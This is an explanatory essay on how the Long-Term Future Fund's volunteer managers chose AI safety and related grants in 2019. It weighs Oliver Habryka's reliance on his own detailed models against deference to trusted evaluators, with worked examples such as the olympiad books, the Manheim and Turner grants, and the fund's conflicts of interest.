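# Own judgment or trusted evaluators: how the Long-Term Future Fund chose AI safety grants

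## The Long-Term Future Fund and how it chose grants in 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and granted them to projects meant to improve the long-term future, chiefly by reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence and other possible catastrophes. It was part of EA Funds, a donation platform of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and work do the most good. The fund started in 2017 and closed in 2026. AI safety had few funders when it started, but by the time it closed other grantmakers were running large programmes in the field, according to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

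In April 2019 the fund published a list of grants with write-ups explaining them, some unusually long. Oliver Habryka, a volunteer on the committee, wrote most of them. He thought that funders in the movement tended to give little feedback, so he set out his reasons and hesitations for each grant. For some projects he could explain in detail how he thought the money would do good. For others he could not, or even doubted the research, and relied largely on the opinion of people he trusted. The write-ups therefore raised the question of whether a grantmaker should fund only projects whose value he can explain to himself, or may also rely on the judgment of others. This question is hard to avoid in AI safety, where the work is specialised and nobody can yet say which lines of research will matter.

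### The managers and the Centre for Effective Altruism

The Long-Term Future Fund at first had a single manager, Nick Beckstead. Before the November 2018 grant round, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran EA Funds, replaced him with a team of five and kept him as an adviser. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, CEA said that five people could spend more time vetting applicants and their plans, write fuller explanations, and hear of more projects through their separate networks. CEA thought the largest risk was plausibly that a team would fail to agree or fall into bad group dynamics.

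Matt Fallshaw, a cofounder of the wallet company Bellroy, chaired the team. The other fund managers were Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Habryka. Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation joined Beckstead as a second adviser. Habryka worked on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, and had earlier worked at CEA. None of the five was paid to manage the fund. Habryka wrote in the comments on the fund's April announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) that the team had been chosen deliberately to try to combine people with different networks, and that he was the only member living full time in the San Francisco Bay Area.

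Formally, the managers only recommended grants. CEA then checked whether each grant fitted its charitable purposes and whether it could make the payment in practice, and if so paid it. Habryka estimated that this process cost roughly $2,000 per grant, mostly in staff time, and gave this as a reason for the fund's minimum grant of $10,000.

### The April 2019 round

The fund took applications for about a month, then reopened them for another two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers received almost 100 applications and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 in total. The donation equalled more than three quarters of that amount.

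Three of the 23 recommendations were for organisations: $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and $50,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical work on AI safety, and to Ought, a nonprofit trying to apply ideas about AI alignment in practice. The other 20 were for individuals and small projects, ranging from $10,000 to $70,000. Among these, Alex Turner, a doctoral student, would work on ways to limit an AI system's side effects, Robert Miles would make videos explaining AI alignment, and Johannes Heidecke's team would run a research camp for newcomers to the field. Several grants supported forecasting platforms, and one paid for a biosecurity meeting.

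CEA paid 21 of the 23 grants, worth $875,150. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) page explains why CEA did not pay the other two, which totalled $48,000. Mikhail Yagudin had asked for $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific reasoning to medallists at mathematics olympiads. A private donor paid for the books while CEA was still deciding. Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor recovering from burnout, had asked for $20,000 to think about rationality and test new projects. Her application did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor funded it instead. In its stated objections to the Lee grant, which concerned law and scope, CEA did not dispute the managers' view that the project was worth funding.

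The write-ups were unevenly divided:

| Fund manager | Write-ups | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | 15 | $649,000 |
| Matt Wage | 4 | $166,250 |
| Alex Zhu | 3 | $90,000 |
| Helen Toner | 1 | $17,900 |
| Matt Fallshaw | 0 | – |

Habryka and a commenter both spoke of 14 write-ups, but the page has 15 under his name, including those for the two grants that CEA did not pay. The table doesn't show who decided on each grant, because the manager most excited about a grant wrote it up if he or she had time. The lengths vary for the same reason. Toner's single entry is two sentences long, while Habryka's on CFAR runs to pages, but the managers may have discussed a grant at length even if its entry is short. Habryka warned that his write-ups gave only his personal view, which was one part of the fund's assessment.

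### Two ways of voting

Habryka described the procedure in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post, after a reader asked how the committee had reached its list. The managers put all applications into a spreadsheet with a column for each manager and adviser. Each person went through them mostly alone and scored them from -5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The group then held a series of video calls to discuss every application that at least one person thought was a good idea. They agreed on follow-ups, such as interviewing an applicant or writing to a referee, and took the results to the next call. Between calls, Habryka debated particular grants one to one with other managers, along with general disagreements such as how much the fund should give to individuals at all. Scores changed a good deal as a result. By the end, almost every successful grant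 had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

The rule on conflicts of interest cannot have been strict. Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 for independent research, lived in the same house as Habryka, who wrote that the grant was based mainly on his own recommendation. Habryka disclosed this and gave it as a reason for hesitating.

Some managers disliked the scoring, and Habryka's own objection was that it pushed the committee towards consensus. Many of the highest totals belonged to grants that everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was necessarily excited about. For example, an application that five managers each rated +1 would total 5. It would rank above an application that one manager rated +5, three rated 0 and one rated -1, which would total 4. If the best opportunities in a field tend to look odd to most people, adding up scores will tend to miss them.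 But Habryka also said that nearly every grant had two fairly strong supporters, so the effect in this round was perhaps milder than the example suggests.

In the second half of the review month, the managers tried a different method. Each proposed grants totaling 15 percent of the available budget, and further grants totaling another 45 percent. A grant on a manager's 15 percent list went through mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed it. The committee then added grants from the 45 percent lists until the money ran out. Five managers could commit 75 percent of the budget if each spent their full 15 percent on different grants. If the budget was close to the $923,150 recommended, each manager's 15 percent was about $138,000, enough for four $30,000 grants but not for the $150,000 grant to CFAR.

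Under summed scores, a manager who was enthusiastic about a grant had to win some support from colleagues, or at least keep them from marking the application down. With a 15 percent share, the manager only needed colleagues not to veto the grant. A colleague who knew little about category theory, for example, could let a grant pass because Zhu believed in it. The scheme gave more weight to one person's detailed reasons by having the other four managers rely on that person's judgment.

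The choice of scheme made little difference. The second method added one grant and dropped one, and the managers adopted its list. The round was a poor test of the two schemes because the same people had discussed the same applications at length before they filled in the second spreadsheet.

### The August 2019 round

Fallshaw left the team that summer, leaving four managers. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) named Wage as the new chair.

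The fund's next round was less than half the size. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) page lists 13 grants worth $415,697, including a second grant to the AI Safety Camp and $75,080 for Jess Whittlestone's research on AI policy. The version that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted on the forum gives a total of $439,197, but the grants listed there add up to $409,197, with no visible reason for the $30,000 gap. The two lists differ because a grant to the fiction writer Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg is $20,000 on the fund's page and $13,500 on the forum. The fund's page is the better source because its grants add up to the stated total.

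Three more recommended grants did not go ahead because the applicants found other funding or changed their plans. The largest was another $150,000 for CFAR, which a private donor covered.

Habryka estimated, very roughly, that this round was 25 percent less cost-effective than the April one. He said he could think of projects he would rather have funded than most of those on the list, but the fund mainly chose among the applications it received. He often backed a project because it was one of the few of its kind on offer and passed a moderate bar for quality. Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong, drafted some of the write-ups in both rounds, and the two revised the drafts until they matched what Habryka thought.

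### Inside view, outside view and deference

Suppose a doctoral student in statistics asks the fund for $30,000. She wants to spend a year working on a method that makes a neural network flag inputs that are unlike anything in its training data.

A manager takes an inside view if he judges the application by his own understanding of how the project would work. He might believe that AI systems will do the most harm in situations their designers never tested, and that a warning signal would give operators time to step in. After looking at the student's method, he thinks it would still work on much larger networks, and he expects developers to adopt it because it takes little computing power to run. He could be wrong about any of these beliefs, and he can say what would change his mind about each one.

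When taking an outside view, the manager looks at how similar grants turned out instead of relying on such an account. He finds that four of the last ten year-long grants to doctoral students led to useful papers. The applicant has finished two earlier projects on time, and another funder has offered half the money. The manager may recommend the grant on that basis without having an opinion about neural networks.

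Deference means adopting another person's assessment because one trusts their judgment, without checking the reasoning oneself. If the manager phones a researcher who knows the subject, hears that the method is promising, and recommends the grant, he has used the researcher as a trusted evaluator. If he had also asked why, followed the answer and found it convincing, the call would have improved his own inside view. Deference can also be hard to distinguish from the outside view, because the other funder's offer is itself somebody's opinion. The manager is deferring if he simply adopts that opinion, and taking the outside view if he weighs it as one piece of evidence among several.

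Habryka used this vocabulary himself in the Long-Term Future Fund's April write-ups. He said that his "inside views" counted against Turner's line of research and that he was mostly deferring to others on its merits. He cited other funders' support for MIRI as an outside view in its favour.

Whose judgment settles a grant is a separate matter from whether the fund can give reasons that an outsider can follow and check. On the April page, managers who relied on their own judgment did not always explain it well, though arguments about the fund often assume that the two go together. Habryka argued for the olympiad books from his own model, at length and step by step. Zhu also relied heavily on his own judgment, but for each of his three grants he wrote that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant. A reader can do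 little with that except trust him. Wage's entry for the researcher Shahar Avin cited one earlier report and recommendations from several trusted people he did not name. Habryka did not name his evaluators for Turner either, but he said how much weight their view carried and what he doubted himself, which tells a donor much more about how the decision was made.

The reasons that are easiest to explain may also differ from the ones behind a decision. Habryka thought that some of his grants had "more publicly defensible" arguments than those he published, and he apologised that the models he had actually relied on were harder to follow. In a comment on the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post, he argued that a grantmaker should first choose whatever looks most effective, taking into account evidence that is hard to communicate, and then put serious effort into explaining the choice and looking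 for objections to it.

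## The case for funding from one's own detailed model

Habryka's advice to choose first and explain afterwards does not settle how much of a grantmaker's knowledge may come from other people. He states no general rule against deference in the two 2019 reports, and he recommended some grants mainly on the basis of what other people told him. His arguments for relying on one's own model are scattered across his reasons for particular grants and his answers to critics.

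In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Habryka said he published his models partly so that donors could see what kinds of projects the fund was likely to support and decide whether to give to it. He also said he would consider a strong argument against his reasoning a great win, because he wanted the fund's grants to improve.

### Evidence that is easy to pass on

Habryka's fullest argument against funding only what outsiders can check is in his write-up on CFAR for the Long-Term Future Fund's August round. He compared CFAR with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bednets for people in poor countries. Donors can easily see what the charity does, and would notice if it started paying for political campaigns. Habryka then imagined a version of the charity whose staff did whatever they thought best, which might mean deworming pills one year and medical research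 the next. An evaluator would have to judge how well the staff think and what the organisation is like inside, and might only be able to tell other people that he trusts the staff.

Habryka thought CFAR was closer to the imagined charity. He wanted it to become somewhat easier to understand, but he thought far too many organisations made the opposite mistake. They choose work that will look good to donors, and people learn to game any simple measure that brings rewards.

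Lynette Bye, who received an August grant of $23,000 to coach people on productivity, had published about 60 testimonials from clients, none of which mentioned anything negative. Habryka reasoned that an unbiased sample would have included some complaints, so he learned little from the testimonials. He much preferred another applicant's approach of asking people to write to the fund anonymously. He distrusted interviews for a similar reason, since applicants try to look good in them. In the April comments he wrote that a few hours of working on a problem with someone were much better evidence. A grantmaker can hardly pass that evidence on to a donor. He also has it only for people he has already worked with, so a fund that relies on it will favour its managers' acquaintances.

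Being willing to use private evidence matters most if a few projects do most of the good. Habryka expected they would, and wrote in April that a funder should therefore be ready to put a lot more money into its best guesses. But he added that the argument only works if the funder can tell which projects will be exceptional, and that he had a lot of trouble putting limits on his uncertainty. He rated MIRI very highly but recommended only $50,000 for it, partly because it already had enough money and partly because he could not settle this question.

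### The olympiad books

The $28,000 grant for books at mathematics olympiads shows the method best, because Habryka had no strong endorsement of the applicant to rely on. Mikhail Yagudin wanted the organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad to award printed sets of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, as prizes. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Habryka divided the case for the grant into questions about the book, its readers and the team.

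He began by saying that a substantial number of the people he considered the best in the community had come to it through the novel, including some of the round's grantees and some of the people choosing the grants. In his account, the book teaches by letting the reader follow someone's reasoning from the inside, as its characters form hypotheses, make predictions and give up ideas that fail. He added that findings from psychology, genetics and probability theory limit what can happen in the story, and that a careful reader can work out much of the plot in advance.

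Next he asked whether olympiad contestants were good recipients for the book. He believed olympiads select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants are also young, and many have not yet chosen a university, so a book could still change what they do with their lives. He had taken part in events run by SPARC, a summer programme for talented school students, and had found the students altruistic and ambitious.

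Habryka called the team "the weakest link in the argument", because he did not know Yagudin. But Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and the people who had printed the novel in Russian, and both groups had carried out similar projects. Habryka also thought the grant could do only limited harm.

Several commenters asked about the price. The application allowed for about 650 sets at $43 each, or $27,950 in total. Yagudin explained that $43 was an upper bound and that the sets for the girls' olympiad would probably cost $34 to $40. Each set had four hardback volumes and about 2,000 pages. The total was close to the $30,000 that the fund gave to each of several individual researchers. On that comparison, the grant would be worthwhile if the books led just one of the 650 contestants to do additional research worth as much as one of those grants. Nobody could measure so small a chance in advance,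 so a funder had to rely on some model of how the books would influence their readers.

A commenter named Morgan objected that the grant fell short of effective altruism's standard of evidence. Morgan accepted that the fund could take risks, but thought that a risky grant without data needed an abundance of strong reasoning and did not find it here. To draw contestants into effective altruism, Morgan argued, the fund could have used a free talk by the philosopher Peter Singer or one of several books on the subject that cost much less than $43. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the fund had picked the young people who needed it least. Morgan's complaint was that Habryka had given little reason to think the books were the best use of the money, not that they would achieve nothing.

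Habryka answered that he was not trying to recruit anyone. He thought it would be wrong to persuade school students to join a movement, and that the books Morgan suggested would look like an attempt to do so. Some of the organisers had read and liked the novel, and they would not have handed out books they were not excited about. He was also confident, from his time at SPARC, that olympiad winners lacked some of the skills the novel teaches. He thought a few people produce most intellectual progress, so even a small improvement in how the most able people reason could be worth a lot. Ben Pace, who had helped draft the write-ups, gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who advises politicians and the founders of AI companies. Pace attributed this influence to reasoning skills well above a typical olympiad contestant's.

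These replies answer the objection about cheaper books better than the one about missing evidence. Habryka's main observation was that many able people had come to the community through the novel. That is evidence about recruitment, which he said was not his aim. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, he called the novel very likely the most important means of recruiting productive AI alignment researchers. The observation also covers only the readers whom the book moved. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had read it, so even a few hundred converts would be a tiny share, and olympiad contestants might respond better or worse than other readers.

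Still, the write-up was detailed enough that Morgan could attack the argument one step at a time. Other commenters then argued over whether four thick volumes would put students off and whether a booklet of the opening chapters would work better. Yagudin said he had no time to test this at the girls' olympiad but would consider the comments for the 2020 competition.

### Grants that look absurd

Another commenter listed several of the April grants in terms that made them sound ridiculous, such as $28,000 for hardback fan fiction and $39,000 for "unsuccessful" videos. Someone else thought there was a serious argument behind the rudeness, which was that if a grant looks absurd from the outside view, a funder should be very sure of its inside view before going ahead. This second commenter thought the case for the olympiad books was strong enough to pass that test, but that the movement sometimes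 forgot to apply it.

In a reply that appears to be his, Habryka objected that finding an idea intuitively weird is not the same as taking an outside view, and that weirdness is a "pretty bad predictor of impact" in either direction. How weird a grant seems also depends heavily on wording. A reader who hears that Robert Miles's videos were unsuccessful will laugh at the grant, but the commenter had offered no evidence that they were, and Miles's videos for a popular computing channel often drew more than 100,000 views. Habryka thought people should notice the feeling of weirdness and check whether there was a real argument behind it. Reliance on that feeling worried him because he thought how weird a project looked was already the biggest factor in whether the movement's large funders would support it.

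He was told that the feeling of weirdness protects people from cults and manipulators when they cannot say what is wrong. A committee that has weeks to ask for reasons needs this protection less than a newcomer does. But some of the committee had come to the community through the novel, so they were badly placed to notice what an outsider would find odd about it. A proper outside view would have required a record of what became of students who received books in earlier giveaways, and neither side had one.

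Habryka told Morgan that he would keep arguing for early-stage and potentially weird-looking grants for as long as he was on the committee, and that donors should know this.

### Information cascades and the Manheim grant

Habryka also wanted his own model because of information cascades, in which people share their beliefs without their reasons and treat each other's agreement as evidence. Suppose five funders each know a little about a field. The first hears one encouraging rumour and announces that the field is promising. The second has a mild reason for doubt but keeps it to himself and agrees. The other three see two funders agree and join them. An outsider now counts five supporters, although all their support comes from one rumour.

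Habryka raised this worry in the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, when he recommended $30,000 for David Manheim, a policy researcher. Manheim planned to spend two or three months studying how governments and companies might behave as AI systems grew stronger, building on his similar work on biological weapons. Habryka thought that work on biological risks was valuable, but he was uncomfortable with how little he understood of it. Specialists were reluctant to tell him what had convinced them, partly because they feared the details could be dangerous, so he could not rule out that they agreed because they had copied one another. He wrote that he could not defer to them on the substance while neither he nor others could evaluate their reasoning.

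Habryka trusted Manheim's sense of what was worth working on enough to defer to it, even though he was not excited about the project himself. He had a low opinion of academic work on international relations, though he admitted that he had read little of it. But Manheim had a doctorate in public policy and a strong record as a forecaster, and had written a paper with Scott Garrabrant of MIRI on how a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Habryka also gave a lot of weight to the fact that Manheim explained his thinking openly online, where other people could challenge it. He said that he would probably not have recommended the grant without this record of public discussion, and that he would hesitate to fund Manheim again if Manheim stopped discussing his work publicly. He told Manheim to work on whatever he judged best.

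The grant suggests that a funder may defer to someone else's judgment if that person reasons in public. This condition makes sense as a protection against cascades, because when an expert publishes his reasons, somebody may find a mistake in them even if the funder never looks for one. The protection fails if everyone assumes that somebody else has checked.

Habryka did not hold to the condition strictly. In the same write-up he favoured funding the people who worked on existential risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. He gave Manheim's work with their biological risk teams as one reason for trusting him, although he had just said that he could not evaluate how people in that field reasoned. He also recommended $150,000 for CFAR largely because he trusted its leaders, though he found its plans hard to understand. The Manheim grant therefore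 supports preferring advisers who show their reasoning, but not a ban on relying on advisers.

Second-hand opinions can also simply be about the wrong event. After Habryka approved $41,000 for the AI Safety Camp in August, he learned that some of the feedback he had received was about a summer school with some of the same organisers. In April he had said he wanted to talk with the camp's organisers before renewing its grant, but he had not found the time. That conversation might have exposed the mix-up.

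### A detailed model that did not decide the grant

Three of Habryka's longest August write-ups were for grants that other managers wanted more than he did. He wrote them because he had more time, and said that the fund might not have made these grants if he had been deciding alone. One of the grants gave $36,635 to free Chris Chambers, a professor at Cardiff University, from teaching so that he could promote Registered Reports. Under this format, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to accept the paper before the researchers collect any data, so it cannot later reject the paper for having dull results.

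Habryka thought the format would help science if more journals offered it, but might do harm if every clinical trial had to use it. He imagined researchers testing 100 treatments for a disease, each unlikely to work. A leading journal that had to decide in advance would reject all 100 papers. If one treatment then succeeded, few people would hear of it because the paper would appear in an obscure journal. He also feared that journals would lose the chance to select papers for the clarity of their explanations, and that reviews would take longer. He supported the grant anyway because he did not expect the format to become compulsory.

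Habryka said the fund would have made the grant without this model, which he worked out while thinking the grant through for the write-up. He expected the model to be a fairly good guide to his future recommendations. For this grant, he relied more on a report about the project by Hauke Hillebrandt for Let's Fund, a group that researches giving opportunities, and said he probably would not have been comfortable recommending the grant without it. A long explanation is therefore weak evidence that a manager chose a grant based on their own model, and readers know how this grant came about only because Habryka told them.

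### Habryka on professional grantmakers

Habryka returned to the subject in a podcast, probably recorded in 2026, with Austin Chen of the charitable funding platform Manifund. Chen warns that AI edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant, so the general argument is more reliable than the exact words.

Habryka said he did not believe grantmaking benefits from being a specialised profession, because people who only give out money do not experience the work they have to judge. His main example was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He thought it had stayed on course in the past because many of its staff also did research and published their ideas, which they had since stopped doing. He also criticised Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, for relying on close relationships with its funders. Chen records that he preferred the early approach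 of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which earned donors' trust by letting them follow its reasoning.

Part of this view goes back to 2019, when Habryka said in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April report that almost everyone with a record of good judgment in the field already had another full-time job. He expected the quality of the fund's decisions to fall drastically if it demanded much more of their time. But he also wanted the movement to train and recruit more people who could assess grants. A full-time grantmaker would presumably have found time to talk with the organisers of the AI Safety Camp.

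Habryka told Chen that he wanted to improve on a system he had helped build for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work. Several recommenders read the applications, and each ranks the organisations in the order he would fund them. A donor then chooses how to divide money among the recommenders and can see which grants would follow. Habryka objected to that fund's wish that every recommender read every application, and wanted them to concentrate on the fields they knew. Donors would still be deferring to the recommenders, but they could read the reasoning before committing any money, so a donor who had planned to give $2 million could find it poor and give $200,000 or nothing.

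## The case for relying on evaluators the grantmaker trusts

No fund manager can understand every subject that applicants want to work on. The April 2019 grants alone covered category theory, biosecurity, forecasting software, moral psychology and AI governance. A manager who funded only what he could explain from his own knowledge would turn down good work because he had not studied the subject. The managers were volunteers with other jobs, so they had little time to study new subjects.

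### The cost of vetting a stranger

A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's April report objected that the fund should not appoint managers who were too busy to vet people they did not know. Habryka replied in the comments that he thought a manager who knew an applicant only from the application form needed at least 5 more hours, and often 10, to interview the applicant, collect references and think the case through. Most of the projects required a lot of skill, and he expected grants made without this work to do more harm than good on average. For the same reason, he rejected the reader's other suggestion, to hide the applicants' names and judge only the proposals.

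Vetting 100 applications for 5 to 10 hours each would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Habryka expected a first screen to remove about half of them, leaving 250 to 500 hours of work. In his comment, he gave that figure for all 100 applications and then said it could perhaps be halved, so he seems to have counted the screen twice. This hardly affects his conclusion that the extra vetting would have required about two full-time people for the month of the review. If one person works 165 hours a month, 250 to 500 hours plus the 80 or so that the round already took would require between two and three and a half people.

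The reader replied that a month of work by two people was reasonable for giving away nearly $1 million. In financial terms, this seems right. Another commenter calculated from Habryka's figures that he valued CEA staff time at about $85 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours would cost $42,500, or less than 5 percent of the round. But Habryka was concerned about a shortage of people with good judgment, which money would not quickly fix. He considered hiring a part-time assistant to do interviews and background research, but was unsure who would manage that person.

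Habryka also argued that the fund assessed its grants more thoroughly, per dollar, than almost any other funder in the field. He estimated that GiveWell had about 10 staff assessing $20 million of grants. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, GiveWell spent an hour on every $1,000. If the 80 hours were all that the fund's managers spent on the April round, they spent an hour on every $11,500. His claim therefore depends on also counting the time managers spent following the field in their other work.

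A manager with so few hours gains a lot from a short conversation with someone who already knows the applicant or the subject.

### What Habryka took from other people

Alex Turner's grant is the clearest example in the Long-Term Future Fund's April report. Turner received $30,000 to teach less and do more of his doctoral research on impact measures, which are rules for limiting an AI system's side effects. In Turner's example, a system built to make as many paperclips as possible would stop at a few thousand under such a rule. Habryka admired how Turner had entered the field by working through mathematics textbooks and reviewing them in public, asking for criticism early, and soon producing new ideas of his own. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to help with the central problems of AI alignment, and several researchers had told him they agreed. He worried that the grant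 might draw attention away from better approaches.

He recommended it because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work. He wrote that without their endorsement, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large. He tried to form detailed models of alignment research, but he did not spend enough time on it to give his own view much weight in this case.

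The researchers Habryka had consulted disagreed, and he let the enthusiasm of some outweigh his own doubts and those of the rest. This makes sense for a fund that wants to support several approaches while nobody knows which will work. But most lines of research have a few capable supporters, so this standard would rule out few of them. Habryka also did not explain why he gave Turner's supporters more weight than the sceptics.

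Deference saved more time on the $27,000 grant to Jacob L., who was building a private platform where AI safety researchers could ask skilled forecasters questions. He already had support from other funders and had applied only because of logistical problems with them. Habryka had read some of Jacob's essays and liked the idea, but he did not assess the project in detail because the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on existential risk, had already investigated it more closely.

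By the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, this had become something like a policy. Habryka wrote that the fund should usually step in when FHI or a similar organisation could not do something for logistical reasons. Sören Mindermann, who was starting a doctorate at Oxford, had asked for money to roughly double his annual stipend of £15,000. Habryka was not very excited about the FHI team Mindermann would work with, but he trusted Nick Bostrom and other researchers there enough to recommend $36,982.

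Habryka used other people's support differently when he assessed MIRI. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, he listed MIRI's funders, including Open Philanthropy, BERI, the Future of Life Institute and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, and its advisers, including Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He considered their support alongside his own view of the organization's research and staff, so he was using an outside view rather than simply deferring to them. Such a list can make support look broader than it is. Elsewhere in the report, Habryka mentioned that Andrew Critch had worked at MIRI before founding BERI, so BERI's support was not entirely independent. This is a milder form of the information cascades that worried him in biosecurity.

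He was also willing to defer to MIRI itself. Its core staff had worked on alignment when the field offered little money or status, and he took this as a sign of integrity. If they did something odd and he could not see why, he expected they would often still be right.

### Wage's referees and Zhu's examiners

Matt Wage relied on other people at least as heavily but explained less. He recommended $50,000 for Lucius Caviola to spend two years at Harvard studying the psychology of effective altruism and concern for the long-term future. The only evidence Wage gave about Caviola himself was that an academic the managers trusted had a positive impression of him. The managers may have known much more, but readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's report could not tell what the academic had read, how well the academic knew Caviola, or whether anyone had doubts.

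Alex Zhu planned to use trusted evaluators after the money had been spent. He recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who wanted to clarify basic concepts in AI safety, and wrote that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of their work. An evaluator who reads finished work has better evidence than one who must predict it, and the results can help a funder decide whether to renew the grant. But Zhu did not explain what would count as success. He also relied on MIRI both before and after funding Girardo, because Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, had recommended the grant. If MIRI's researchers were wrong about which questions mattered, they could have approved both the proposal and the results without anybody noticing.

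### The AI Safety Camp

The camp brought newcomers together to work on research projects in small groups. Habryka recommended $25,000 for it in April, after former participants gave him broadly positive feedback. He also discussed it with Nicole Ross, who worked on a separate grants programme at CEA and had considered funding the camp too. Both worried about conflict at a long residential event. Ross added that a bad experience might drive talented people away from the field.

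When the camp applied again, Habryka was less sure about it than about any other grant he recommended that round. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, he wrote that he had little evidence about how the last two camps had gone, and that participants might not be getting enough guidance from experienced researchers. Everyone at the second camp had produced a paper, some code or similar work, but he saw no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on it. The organisers told him that experienced researchers would attend the next camp's workshop for choosing topics, and he recommended the grant.

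Habryka had little evidence to begin with, and even less once he found that some of his feedback was about the other event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School. This kind of mistake is easy to miss when a referee gives only a general opinion, because praise or criticism of one research event could apply equally well to another. If Habryka had asked his sources which projects people worked on and who supervised them, their answers might have revealed the mix-up. He published the correction and wrote that he would not fund another camp without first spending much longer investigating it.

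### Networks and conflicts of interest

Habryka said in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April report that he had turned down some good plans because he had no time to assess the people behind them. He thought this probably explained why the grants favoured people the managers already knew. Peter, a commenter, called this understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where living near or knowing a manager was not a key factor in getting a grant. Another commenter worried that this gave people a reason to live in expensive places.

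Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with the recipients of about 6 of the 14 grants he had written up. He said that second-hand connections and a record of good judgment in public online discussions both mattered a lot. One applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Habryka knew only from an email exchange years earlier. Habryka counted the referral in the applicant's favour because he thought Cowen's writing and grant programme showed good judgment. But he gave it less weight than he might have because he did not know how freely Cowen gave referrals.

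How much a fund can learn from a referee's endorsement depends on how readily the referee gives it. Suppose a quarter of applicants would do good work. If one referee endorses all of them but also 80 percent of the others, an endorsement raises an applicant's chance of doing good work only from 25 to 29 percent. If a stricter referee endorses 80 percent of the good applicants and 10 percent of the others, an endorsement raises the chance to 73 percent. A manager can tell the two referees apart only if he knows their habits, and he is more likely to know them if the referees belong to his own circle.

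Habryka's reply shows that applicants did not have to know him personally, but outsiders may still have had a lower chance of being funded. He also said that competence was often very hard to judge without a shared contact or a public record. By his own count, he had dealt directly with the recipients of about 8 of the 14 grants.

Some of the connections were close. John Salvatier strongly recommended Connor Flexman, Habryka's housemate, but Salvatier had originally asked for the money himself to hire Flexman. That interest made him a weaker referee, though he may still have been right about Flexman's ability. Habryka gave the money directly to Flexman, who could then move to other research if the collaboration failed. In the same round, Zhu recommended Srinivasan, with whom he had founded a software company.

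In the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, Zhu disclosed personal ties to the recipients of three of his four grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Tie to Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Lynn | $23,000 | Living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him when the fund made the grant |
| Roam Research | $10,000 | Its chief executive was a friend and former housemate |
| Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | A friend since their undergraduate years |
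| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | None disclosed |

These three grants made up $53,000 of the $83,000 that Zhu wrote up. To compensate for the conflict of interest over Lynn, the report included a second assessment by Habryka, who praised Lynn's results in mathematics olympiads and his work for two summer programmes. This was useful evidence because Habryka did not live with Lynn, but he knew Lynn and shared Zhu's high opinion of those programmes. His assessment therefore protected better against personal loyalty than against a bias the two managers had in common.

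Jonas Vollmer, who had become head of EA Funds, returned to the issue during the Long-Term Future Fund's public question session in December 2020. He said that donors had seen conflicts of interest in some 2019 grants where there were none or where the managers had dealt with them properly. He could recall one case, which he did not name, that the fund may not have handled well.

Judging applications from one's own model does not avoid the problem. Habryka supported Eli Tyre, who received $30,000 for a range of community projects, because he thought Tyre had exceptional judgment, and a manager usually forms that kind of opinion by knowing the person. Referees can even increase the number of people a manager will consider funding, by vouching for some he has never met. A detailed model helps a stranger most when a project's value depends mainly on the plan. Habryka could argue for the olympiad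 books without knowing Mikhail Yagudin because the books would be the same whoever delivered them. A model helps less with a year of independent research, which depends almost entirely on the researcher.

### Peer review by specialists

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research organisation, proposed that the managers ask people outside their circle. GCRI had applied for a grant in the April round and did not receive one. Habryka published his feedback in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's report. He thought GCRI's research was good but was not confident that it had much effect, and he had reservations about approaching policymakers while the field still understood so little. He added that policy was not his area of expertise.

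Baum answered that somebody who knew the area should then have reviewed that part of the application. He suggested that the fund send proposals to specialists, as scientific funders do, which would bring in more perspectives and mean the managers didn't have to master every field. He offered to review some himself. If three specialists spent two hours each on every one of the 50 applications left after a first screen, the reviews would take 300 hours in total. That is within Habryka's range for extra vetting, but the work would be spread over many more people.

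Baum also pointed out a weakness in his proposal. Studies of scientific funding suggest that reviewers favour work in their own discipline, which would disadvantage an institute like his that combines several. Another difficulty is that, in a small field, the people qualified to review an application are often the applicant's collaborators or competitors.

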